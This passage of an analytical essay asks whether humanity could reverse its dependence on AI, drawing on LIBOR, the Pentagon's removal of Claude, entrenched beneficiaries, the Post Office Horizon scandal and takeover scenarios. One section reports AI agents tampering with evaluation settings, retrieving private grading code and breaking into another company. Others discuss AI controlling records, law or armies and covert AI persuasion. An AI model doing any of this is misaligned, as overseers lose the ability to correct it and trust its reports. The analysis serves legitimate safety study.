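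LIBOR drifted from what it was meant to measure. After the 2008 financial crisis, banks made few of the loans it described, so their estimates were based on little actual lending. For one version of the rate, the panel banks made only fifteen relevant loans in 2016, according to Andrew Bailey, then head of the UK's financial regulator. Some banks had also submitted false estimates to profit from the resulting rate or to look healthier, and regulators fined Barclays for this in 2012.

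Regulators could have abolished LIBOR that year, but contracts worldwide would have lost the rate used to calculate their payments. They first tried to repair it with stricter rules and a new administrator. In 2017 Bailey announced that his agency would stop making banks contribute to LIBOR after 2021, which gave its users more than four years to prepare.

Most of the work went into making LIBOR easier to stop. In 2018 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York began publishing a substitute for the dollar version, based on actual overnight loans, and it ran alongside LIBOR for five years. An industry agreement let thousands of firms amend their existing derivatives contracts together instead of renegotiating each one. As the deadline approached, the authorities moved it to June 2023 for the main dollar rates, giving many older contracts time to expire. Congress passed a law that switched contracts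 to the new rate if they had no workable alternative. For the contracts that remained, the UK regulator kept a formula-based imitation of LIBOR in publication until September 2024.

This is strong evidence that entanglement can be reversed even on a huge scale. However, eleven years passed between the Barclays fine and the end of the main dollar panel. A withdrawal that slow would miss the window of about eight years in Battu's model, if one time unit lasted a year and AI use stayed at 0.8. Dependence also grew after the announcement, because banks kept writing new dollar contracts that used LIBOR until US regulators told them to stop by the end of 2021.

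LIBOR was also easier to replace than an AI-run office would be. It was a single number, and people could replace it with another number plus a fixed adjustment, whereas an office that decides whether people are too ill to work needs a substitute that can exercise judgement. Regulators had authority over all the main banks, so no bank could gain much by keeping the old rate while its competitors gave it up.

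### The Pentagon and Claude

In 2026 the US Department of Defense tried to stop using Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic that parts of the military relied on. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and defence contractors had built it into their products. The department wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

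On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth allowed six months to move the work to another provider, as Bloomberg Government reported in *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). The order tested how fast a large organisation could replace an AI model.

Some departments seemed able to stop using Anthropic's AI quickly after the federal order. The State, Treasury and Health departments said they had done so by the following Monday, according to Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute*. But *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) describes reports that the military used Claude in operations against Iran after the order. In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said it would take more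 than a month even to begin moving those operations to a replacement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that technicians can swap one model for another on a classified network within minutes, but they have to remove each connection to other software separately. Every replacement also needs security approval before it can be used on a classified system. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher who used to work at the Pentagon, said that even installing Microsoft Office there takes months.

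Users also had to learn what mistakes the new models make. People who had worked with Claude for months knew which of its answers needed a second look. Kahn worried that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the replacement made different ones. Withdrawing a system can therefore cause harm even after a substitute arrives, because the substitute can be riskier than the old system for a while.

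On 10 September, two weeks after the six months had run out, Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved. The military had already switched the Maven intelligence system, which it had been using with Claude, months earlier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael expected to finish by the end of the month. The move would then have taken about seven months instead of the planned six, a small overrun for a government software project. The figures come from Michael, who was responsible for the move and did not say how the department had calculated the 90%.

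Conditions for removing Claude were fairly favourable. Kahn told Scientific American that Claude mostly summarised information and had no connection to weapons. Other AI companies were eager for the work, and OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help with the removal. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Amodei saying that troops should not lose important tools during major combat operations. A supplier that wanted to keep the contract could have made the removal much harder.

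The department's statements leave unclear how much it thought it depended on Claude. At a meeting three days before the order, Hegseth told Anthropic that there were many other vendors to choose from. He also warned that the department might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. The threat may have been a bargaining move. If it was sincere, the department was considering compulsion because it expected serious difficulty without the model.

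On 27 August the district court held that the blacklisting was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, but left the department free to choose its own AI supplier. A month later a federal appeals court upheld the ban on military contracts, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, and the department now uses several. This makes it less dependent on any one company, but its dependence on AI may be growing. One official told Vincent that staff must run a piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it into the office. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about a military that gives up AI while its rivals keep it. The Pentagon instead replaced Claude with other companies' AI, and it kept using Claude until those replacements were ready.

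## People and organisations that gain from the system

Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon replace Claude. The benefits office's supplier might instead fight a correction that threatened its main contract. *Entrenched beneficiaries* are people and organisations that gain from a system and have the power to obstruct its correction. They can block a correction even when the people it would help far outnumber them.

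### Why a small group can beat a large one

Suppose, as before, that the benefits office wrongly drives away 20,000 people, which costs them $200 million a year and earns the office's supplier $20 million a year. A $2 million lawsuit would end the practice. That is only $100 per claimant, but a successful lawsuit would help every claimant, including those who paid nothing, so each does best by leaving the cost to others. None could afford to pay for it alone. The supplier can spend $2 million on its defence without asking anybody to contribute.

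The economist Mancur Olson made this argument in general form in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which challenged the assumption that people with a common interest will organise to pursue it. In a large group, members benefit whether or not they contribute, and no member's effort alone is enough to secure the result. Olson's later entry *collective action* (2008) explains that small groups have an advantage because they can use selective incentives, meaning rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member contributes.

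A large group can get round the problem if a charity pays for the lawsuit, or if a lawyer takes it on for a share of the winnings. The problem also affects voting less than organising, because voting takes very little effort. The claimants are in an especially weak position because many are ill, and people who abandoned their claims have no easy way of finding each other.

### Later entrants who paid for the privilege

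Entrenched beneficiaries may resist a correction even if they make no unusual profit. Tullock (1975), in *The Transitional Gains Trap*, observed that many government programmes seem to do little for the industries they were meant to help. Those in the industry when a programme starts do gain, but the price of entering then rises to reflect the expected gains. Later entrants pay that price and earn only a normal return, yet they would lose a lot if the programme ended.

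New York's taxis are a standard example. The city limited the number of cabs by requiring each to have a permit called a medallion. If a medallion brings in an extra $60,000 a year, a buyer who wants a 5% return will pay up to $60,000/0.05, or $1.2 million. Actual prices reached that level, and the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, reports one sale at $1.26 million. A driver who borrowed to buy at that price would be ruined if the city removed the limit. Kay (2004) argues in *nobody wins when there are too few taxis* that phasing the limit out slowly would not avoid the loss, because few people would buy an asset that was certain to lose value.

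Investors in the benefits office's supplier could be in the same position. Those who bought shares after it won the contract paid for the expected profits, including any that came from driving applicants away. They may never have heard of the document requests, but a correction would still cost them money. Other groups have different things to lose:

| Beneficiary | What a correction could cost them | How they could obstruct it |
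|---|---|---|
| AI developers | A contract, or the expense of rebuilding a system | Lobbying, lawsuits, withholding technical help |
| Investors | Part of what they paid for their shares | Campaign donations, pressure on developers |
| Firms that use AI | Lower costs than they would have without it | Lobbying through trade associations |
| Governments | Savings they have already spent elsewhere | Refusing to pay for a substitute |
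| Attached users | A product or companion they value | Public protest |

Firms that use AI do not necessarily keep the gains. The first haulage firm to plan its routes with AI might earn more for a while, but once its rivals copy it, competition forces them all to pass most of the savings on to customers. If a law then made every haulage firm give up AI, customers would bear much of the cost through higher prices.

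People outside the system also gain when a government spends the money it saves. If the region used the caseworkers' salaries to hire nurses, it might have to dismiss those nurses to rehire the caseworkers. The nurses' union would then have a reason to oppose the correction, although its members have nothing to do with disability claims.

### Voters who don't know whether they would win

A majority can reject a correction that would benefit a majority, even without any lobbying. Suppose 51 of 100 voters would each gain 5 from a reform and the other 49 would each lose 1. The net gain would be 255 − 49 = 206. If everyone knew how they would fare, the reform would pass 51 to 49.

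Now suppose that only 49 of the winners know who they are. The other 51 voters know that two of them will gain 5 and 49 will lose 1, but they don't know which. Each of them therefore expects

(2 × 5 − 49 × 1)/51 ≈ −0.76

All 51 vote against the reform, and it fails.

Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, introduced this argument with a different example, in which 60% of people would gain 0.2 each from a reform and 40% would lose 0.2 each. But 60% of people start out in the industry that the reform would shrink, and only a third of them would gain. Because nobody knows who that third will be, everyone in the industry expects to lose about 0.067 and votes against the reform. This result holds even if voters are rational and not afraid of risk.

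Uncertainty can also lead voters to pass a reform that most of them later regret. But they can repeal it once they find out how they fared, whereas voters who reject a reform don't learn how it would have affected them, so they reject it again. Fernandez and Rodrik thought this explained why business groups in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey opposed freer trade, then became its firmest defenders after authoritarian governments had imposed it. The winners could offer to compensate the losers, but once the reform was in place, a majority would want to keep it and stop paying. Voters who foresee this have little reason to trust the offer.

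Voters deciding whether to bring back the caseworkers would face similar uncertainty. Most do not know whether they will ever claim, or whether their claim would be a simple one that the AI systems decide in a day. A trial in one district could help by showing who gains. In the example with 100 voters, the reform would pass if just the two unidentified winners learned that they would gain.

Later work suggests that the bias against reform may be weaker than this. Antonio Ciccone's reply, also called *Resistance to Reform* (2004), points out that people move into the activities a reform rewards and then vote to keep it. *Social Preferences and Voting on Reform* (Paetzel, Sausgruber and Traub, 2014) reports an experiment in which many people who stood to lose from a reform still voted for it because they valued the total gain. Ciccone's point is less encouraging when the reform is adopting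 AI, because people who have rebuilt their businesses around AI will have a reason to vote against giving it up.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT users began protesting within hours. They did little more than complain publicly, and the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts that used the campaign's hashtag. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, often as a friend or companion, and 13% described relying on it for work. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence of how common these feelings were among users. Many people were angry mainly that OpenAI had given them no choice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), which covers about 57,000 posts, also found that users discussed OpenAI's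 conduct slightly more often than their own experiences with the model.

The users gained about six more months with GPT-4o. In January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. That figure probably understates demand, since free users could not choose it. Some business customers kept it until April. Outside developers can still use some versions in their own software, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that this access will end in January 2027.

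OpenAI also said that the users' feedback had shaped later models, including their personality, so part of what people liked about GPT-4o may have outlasted it. The users did not necessarily block a correction, since OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as an upgrade and the protesters thought it made the service worse.

The campaign to save GPT-4o was still going in October 2026, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. One supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that define a trained model, so that people could run their own copies, which OpenAI could not withdraw. Blake reported in November, in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026), that users had also objected to that model's planned retirement. By then OpenAI was already rolling out the replacement.

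### AI money in the 2026 elections

The AI industry had far more money than these users when it tried to influence the US elections of November 2026. It worked partly through super PACs, campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

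Most of the money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future, whose largest donors include two technology investors and OpenAI's president, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state AI rules. It also aims to punish lawmakers who push such rules, according to Stan's earlier article *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026). Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

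Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York politician who had co-written a state AI safety law and was seeking the Democratic nomination for a congressional seat. Leading the Future, the industry network, spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive race was $4.8 million in support of a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost in November. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

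These results count against the strong claim that a rich industry can always buy the political outcomes it needs. They are weaker evidence about how much influence money has in general. Most Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost, so the industry's defeats may partly reflect a bad year for the party. By late October, only 5% of the groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an analysis by The Intercept. A group can also make itself look powerful by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that cryptocurrency groups had done this.

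The public also did not overcome Olson's problem entirely by itself, because Public First relied heavily on one AI company that wanted stricter rules. The ballot measures are better evidence that ordinary voters can defeat a well-funded industry. But Congress still has to write and pass any AI law, and lobbyists will have more influence over its details than voters will.

### How the makers of CFCs lost

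Manufacturers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, lobbied against regulation for more than a decade. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy upper-atmosphere ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. The industry disputed the science. DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when strict regulation began to look unlikely.

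In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC use by the end of the century. In early March 1988, DuPont's chief executive told three US senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. About three weeks later, after an international scientific panel reported ozone losses well beyond Antarctica, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Governments agreed in 1990 to end production by 2000, and later moved the deadline to 1996 for rich countries.

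Scientists could measure ozone from the ground and from satellites, so the CFC manufacturers did not control the evidence. DuPont also had little to lose, since CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue and it could sell the substitutes. The substitutes cost more, so few customers would have bought them while CFCs were legal. Once strict rules were coming, DuPont could gain from a ban that also applied to its competitors.

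The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, which made it harder to profit from refusing to join. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1991, money to help them switch. The treaty stated that their ability to comply would depend on this help, so rich countries had a reason to keep paying. This made their promise of help more credible than the compensation offers that Fernandez and Rodrik doubted.

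Beneficiaries without a good substitute resisted the phase-out for longer. American strawberry growers obtained exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, for about a decade after 2005, when rich countries were supposed to stop using it. Scientists don't expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover from all these chemicals and return to its 1980 state until around 2066.

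The benefits office's supplier might accept a correction on similar terms, if the government paid it to build a system that did not drive ill applicants away and required the same of its competitors. If the supplier earned a share of the savings from unpaid claims, as some of Medicare's reviewers do, a more accurate system would reduce its income, so the government would also have to change how it paid the supplier.

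### Delay or permanent obstruction

Kay thought the harm done by restrictive licences was irreversible and that New York could no longer deregulate its cabs, because medallion owners would lose too much. But Uber and similar firms got round the limit on medallions by selling rides in cars without them. Living Economics, an educational website, describes a near collapse of the medallion market by 2015, with lenders foreclosing on many owners. Kay had predicted the owners' losses, but they did not prevent the change.

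Dublin also limited the number of taxis. Kay mentions a plan to win over licence holders by giving them new licences to sell. An Irish court struck the plan down in 2000, and the government abolished the limit within weeks. Some of the drivers who lost most later received modest hardship payments.

In both cities, the resistance failed when the decision passed to people whom the licence holders could not stop. This suggests that human beneficiaries can rarely block a correction forever by themselves, since their power depends on courts, customers and rivals that can turn against them. They may still hold out for a very long time, as they did in New York, which had limited its cabs since 1937.

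A much shorter delay would matter if the organisation was also losing its skills. In one example from Battu's model, an organisation stopped using AI at time 7, just early enough for its skills to recover on their own. If its supplier had delayed the decision by one time unit, it would have stopped too late. Even if the supplier then lost the political fight, the delay could leave the office unable to return to caseworkers without a retraining programme.

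### When the beneficiaries are AI systems

An AI system has a stake in a correction only if the correction would interfere with a goal it pursues. Many systems may have no such goal. If a system does have one, some of the limits on human beneficiaries could disappear.

Olson's problem arises because people in a large group would rather keep their own time and money. Thousands of copies of an AI model that all pursued the same goal would have no such private interests, so they might cooperate as easily as a single company. Copies that worked for rival firms might still have conflicting goals. An AI system could also be hard to buy off. DuPont accepted the ban partly because it could profit from substitutes, but a system whose only goal was to keep abandoned claims out of the statistics might have no use for anything the government could offer. DuPont's managers and shareholders also needed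 protection from ultraviolet radiation like everyone else, whereas a divergence might not harm an AI system.

Developers replace AI models far more often than companies replace their main shareholders, which currently gives people an advantage. A model could still gain defenders unintentionally. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model optimised to be emotionally responsive can lead users to oppose its removal. If developers then build the same emotional responsiveness into its successors, that trait could survive even though every model is withdrawn.

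People and organisations that gain from the system have to work through other people. A company that supplies a benefits office's AI system, for example, must persuade ministers, pay lawyers and hope that nobody leaks its records. An AI system that already kept the records and advised the ministers would have less need to persuade anyone, though it might also be able to.

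## AI control over the means of correction

The benefits office's AI systems could keep the records and advise the ministers without controlling either. A minister who doubts the advice can ask someone else, and an auditor who doubts the records can call claimants. The AI systems would be in control only if nobody had these alternatives.

### Seven levers

A *lever of correction* is anything people use to make a correction. To correct an organisation, they usually need some combination of records, expert judgement, public opinion, law, money, technical access and force. An AI-run system *controls* a lever if people can use the lever against the system only when the system does what they ask. The definition covers both a system that refuses to comply and one that is too broken to.

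| Lever | People use AI but keep the lever | The AI-run system controls the lever |
|---|---|---|
| Records | AI writes up each claim, and auditors can check it against the original letters | The only account of a claim is one that the AI wrote and can edit |
| Expert judgement | Doctors consult AI about whether an applicant can work | No doctor can judge a claim without the office's AI |
| Public opinion | Journalists use AI to research stories about the office | AI decides which complaints about the office the public hears |
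| Law | Judges use AI to search past cases | AI interprets the rules on its own conduct, and no person can overrule it |
| Money | AI pays bills from a budget that parliament sets | The AI can pay for its own operation after parliament cuts the budget |
| Technical access | AI maintains the software, and engineers have their own way in | Only the AI can change the software or let anyone in |
| Force | Police use AI to plan patrols | Automated police ignore an order to close the office |

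An institution can therefore use AI heavily without giving up control. A court whose clerks all draft with AI keeps its power over the office as long as a judge can read the file and rule against the AI's advice. An AI system that does almost nothing could still control technical access if it held the only password.

Most corrections need several levers, but people can often choose between combinations of them, so an AI-run system would have to block every workable combination to make its divergence uncorrectable. An auditor might find the abandoned claims in the records, ask doctors whether the applicants were really ill, and persuade the minister to pay for new software. The system could stop this by controlling the records alone. Parliament could still act on newspaper reports, pass a law and pay every applicant a flat rate from the treasury, using neither the office's records nor its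 software.

### When the repair needs the thing that is broken

People can also lose a means of correction when nothing opposes them. In a *circular dependence*, they need a system to repair that same system, as when the only spare key is inside the locked house.

On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, a command meant to check the capacity of Facebook's internal network disconnected all its data centres. A checking tool should have blocked the command but had a bug. The servers that tell the rest of the internet where to find Facebook then became unreachable too, because they had lost contact with the data centres. The failure broke many of the tools Facebook's engineers normally used to investigate outages (Facebook, 2021). Their backup route into the network was also down, so they had to travel to the data centres, where security measures against intruders slowed them down. Facebook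 still considered the extra security worth the slower recovery. An AI-run system could present a similar trade-off, since protecting it against tampering also makes its faults harder to correct.

In July 2022, an outage at the Canadian telecoms company Rogers cut off more than 12 million customers, some of them for about a day. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024) found that staff had deleted a filter, which let a flood of routing data crash the central routers. The network used for remote repairs ran through those same routers. Staff also relied on Rogers phones, so the company had to send them SIM cards from its competitors before they could talk to each other properly. They took about 14 hours to find the cause, partly because they could not at first get the error logs from the failed routers.

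Rogers's earlier successes contributed to the failure. The company had rated its seven-phase network upgrade as high-risk, but after five phases went well, its risk software rated the sixth as low-risk. Staff therefore did not have to test the change in a laboratory or seek higher approval. A benefits office with several years of good figures could receive less scrutiny in the same way.

Engineers ended the Facebook and Rogers outages using tools that did not depend on the failed network, such as physical access and other companies' phones. Rogers has since built a separate network for repairs. It told the Canadian regulator, the CRTC, that it had carried out all of Xona's recommendations, according to the CRTC's *General Information* page on the outage. Engineers can remove a circular dependence like this once they know about it. At Facebook and Rogers they found out quickly because the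 network was obviously down.

### Records as evidence against the people who reported errors

The British Post Office's circular dependence was in its evidence, which made the dependence much harder to discover. In 2000 the Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon calculated how much cash each branch should hold. Faults sometimes made this figure too high, so money appeared to be missing. The Post Office demanded the money from the sub-postmasters who ran the branches and prosecuted hundreds of them for theft, fraud or false accounting.

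The Court of Appeal's *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021) describes how the Horizon system made its errors hard to challenge. Sub-postmasters could not dispute a figure within Horizon. They had to ring a helpline, and the Post Office then treated the sum as an undisputed debt. Some paid it themselves. Others could not pay and falsified their accounts to hide the shortfall, which gave prosecutors a real offence to charge. Fujitsu could also change a branch's data without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, and a transaction it inserted would look like the sub-postmaster's own.

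The Post Office later treated the convictions as support for Horizon. In 2010 its head of product and branch accounting wrote an internal report that cited the record of prosecutions in the system's favour. The report also considered an independent review, but warned that the Post Office would have to disclose any such review in court, and that all its prosecutions would have to stop if it appeared to doubt its own system.

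According to the court's official summary, *Josephine Hamilton and Others v Post Office Limited* (2021), the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof. Defendants had to prove that no money was missing, without the documents that might have helped them. Each conviction seemed to confirm that Horizon was reliable. English courts also presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) invited evidence about how this rule should change.

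Fujitsu kept a complete and accurate log of every keystroke in the branches, and the Post Office had a contractual right to see it. Using the log would have taken time and money, and the Post Office used less reliable management data instead. Engineers from Royal Mail, then part of the same group as the Post Office, also saw phantom transactions when they visited one branch, but Fujitsu still blamed the operator. So the Post Office and Fujitsu, rather than Horizon, controlled the records in the sense defined above, and they protected Horizon.

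### What broke the circle

Sub-postmasters began reporting errors in 2000, but they made progress only when they found people outside the Post Office who could act. In 2009 the trade magazine Computer Weekly reported the problems, and sub-postmasters formed a campaign group. In 2012 the Post Office hired accountants, who found faults in Horizon. The Post Office set up a mediation scheme but closed it in 2015. A group of 555 claimants then went to court, according to *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Bill*, a House of Lords briefing (Evennett, 2024).

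The lawsuit brought out internal documents that earlier defendants had never seen, and witnesses who knew the system from the inside. Computer Weekly reports that the judge found two of them extremely useful: a former Fujitsu employee who had become a whistleblower, and Fujitsu's chief architect for the Post Office. The architect testified for the Post Office, but his evidence damaged its case so badly that it almost had to disown him. In December 2019 the judge found 25 bugs that could have affected branch accounts, and evidence that 22 of them had caused lasting errors.

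A company that finances lawsuits had paid for the case, which solved the problem Olson described. The Post Office settled for £42.5 million plus costs, but £31 million of the settlement went to the financing company. That left the claimants £11.5 million, less than the roughly £18 million in shortfalls they had claimed.

The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, after an independent commission had reviewed the cases. But by February 2024 courts had overturned only 103 of an estimated 983 convictions. A television drama had renewed public attention that January (Lane, 2024, *The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Bill will do little to salvage damaged reputations*). In May, Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions at once (UK government, 2024, *Post Office (Horizon) Convictions Quashed*). The chair of the public inquiry was still preparing the rest of its final report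 in July 2026 (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*).

The Post Office controlled the records and, as a private prosecutor, part of the legal process, but not the High Court, Parliament, the press or the claimants' funding. This is good evidence that people can correct a system whose owner controls some of the means of correcting it, but the judgment came 19 years after the first reports.

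AI might have made Horizon's errors easier or harder to expose. AI could have checked the keystroke logs cheaply, so cost would have been a poor excuse for ignoring them. But the claimants also needed the two Fujitsu witnesses. If AI systems had built and maintained Horizon, there might have been no engineer who could testify about its faults.

### A state that needs its citizens less

The sub-postmasters eventually got help from institutions that sometimes respond to ordinary people. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect AI to make such institutions less responsive, as part of a wider loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. They argue that governments look after their citizens partly because of elections, but also because they need citizens to pay taxes, staff the army and police, and make the law work.

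A government funded by taxes on people's work has a reason to educate people and keep them productive. It would have less reason to if most of its revenue came from AI companies' profits. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which rely largely on income such as oil revenue. Because these states tax their citizens little, citizens take less part in politics, and rulers can use that income to keep the army and the elite loyal.

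Soldiers and police officers limit a government because they can refuse its orders or stand aside while others overthrow it. Even a totalitarian ruler needs some of them to obey. AI could replace many of them, and it could also help a government predict and prevent protests.

The law depends on people too, since officials and judges use discretion in applying it. If AI systems drafted and interpreted most laws, the laws might become so complicated that nobody could use them without AI. Politicians might still vote on each law but rely on AI to tell them what it should contain and what existing law means.

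AI could weaken people's influence in this way without controlling any means of correction. Citizens could still refuse to pay tax, and police officers could still strike, but the government would no longer need to give in. Some remedies could make this worse. If the government supported people who had lost their jobs to AI, they would depend on a government that no longer needed them.

Institutions can correct each other, as Parliament and the courts eventually did with the Post Office. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can spread harm, citing the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence government policy and public attitudes. Correction is probably more likely when one institution fails while the others still work well than when all of them weaken together.

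The comparison with oil states suggests that people can lose political power when their government no longer needs them, but not that they always will. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners no longer work or serve in the army, yet governments try to win their support because they vote. So political rights can outlast the need that may have helped to produce them, although pensioners live in countries that still need their younger citizens.

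A state that no longer needed its citizens might still have human rulers. If those rulers could correct the benefits office but preferred not to, its divergence from human interests would still be correctable, though this would make little difference to claimants.

### Automated armies

Force is often the last means of correction left. People who had lost control of the records, the courts and the money could still send soldiers to cut the power to a data centre, unless the soldiers were machines that ignored the order.

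After a journalist at Vox described the slow catastrophe as one in which humans become irrelevant, Carl Shulman wrote in comments under Christiano's 2019 essay that such accounts mislead readers into imagining that no robot army seizes control. He argued that every effective army would be automated by that stage, and that any conflict with the AI systems would involve military force that people could not overcome, even if they were united.

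Christiano agreed that robot armies were important in the sudden version of the catastrophe. In the slow version, he did not consider them a short-term concern, because developers could probably build systems that avoided obvious harms such as killing people. He wanted to describe the last period in which people could still have acted, which would be long over by the time robot armies were killing everyone. But he granted that a robot takeover would follow soon afterwards, perhaps within about a year.

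Shulman also doubted that a world could stay partly out of control for long. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to repair the rest, while people who had lost the power to reverse things would then lose nearly everything. He could imagine an exception in which AI systems took over the United States and China while Japan's AI systems remained under human control.

The exchange shows that the slow stories assume people will automate their armies before they find out that they need human soldiers. In a country with human soldiers, an AI-run company could survive an order to close only by winning over enough people, as human beneficiaries have to. But force does not remove the problem of dependence, because soldiers who close the benefits office's data centre cannot decide its claims.

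### Evidence from 2026

AI agents have already interfered with the evaluations that developers use to find faults. According to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents ran commands on the company's research computers in July 2026, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. OpenAI agents were also responsible for a break-in at another company that month. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated the break-in and concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. An AI system may therefore have quite narrow reasons for tampering with the feedback used to correct it. But OpenAI could establish what its agents had done, so they did not control the company's records.

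The evidence on public opinion is mixed. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which covert persuasion worked much less well than open argument. Whenever a certain economic policy came up, a chatbot argued against the user's view without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 21 points.

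This suggests that a chatbot would struggle to change a country's opinion by slipping arguments into everyday conversations. Open persuasion is powerful, but rival parties and companies can use it against each other. An AI system would come closer to controlling public opinion if most people got their news through it and it could leave out stories about its own failures, a situation neither experiment tested.

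AI systems might never need to seize the means of correction if people gave it to them. In late November, AI leaders argued in public about whether people should do this. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and think that in many cases it should. The article also cited past remarks by Anthropic's Dario Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic.

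Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

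All three executives say that people should stay in charge. Amodei's distinction is close to the one between controlling a lever and using AI, but the benefits office is hard to place on either side. Deciding one claim is a task, but an AI system that decides every claim, under rules it also interprets, is governing part of claimants' lives, even if nobody chose to let it govern.

### Whether control alone would be enough

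An AI system that controlled all seven levers everywhere could make a divergence uncorrectable even if no other mechanism were present. People might still have the skills to run things, a substitute ready and no human opponents, yet be unable to act. The other three mechanisms are weaker because people can retrain, build substitutes and outvote beneficiaries unless something prevents them, as AI systems with enough control could.

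AI systems would need a great deal of power to control the means of correction. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) examines what would follow if AI systems actively sought power and gained a lot of it. He distinguishes the power to do things from power over other people. Someone who cures cancer may become rich and powerful while giving patients more power over their own lives. So even if AI systems became very powerful, this would not automatically disempower anyone.

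Bales then distinguishes three kinds of human disempowerment. In domination, AI systems use illegitimate power to direct what people do. Incapacitation means people can no longer build good lives for themselves, for example because AI systems have taken the resources they need. Disenfranchisement means humanity loses its influence over the future of civilisation.

Bales finds a fairly strong case for radical forms of these only if AI systems become extremely powerful. The systems' goals also matter. A system that must advise on one share purchase within the next minute would gain little from controlling civilisation, but a system whose goal is to make unlimited money might benefit from it. Trading with people might also take fewer resources and be safer for AI systems than fighting them, especially if people could ally with other AI systems. Bales considers the case for such extreme power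 speculative and the question unsettled.

The paper gives reason not to infer too quickly that powerful AI would leave humanity powerless. But it does not rule out humanity losing power gradually, because it mostly sets aside the cumulative effects of many systems with modest goals, which are central to Christiano's slow scenario.

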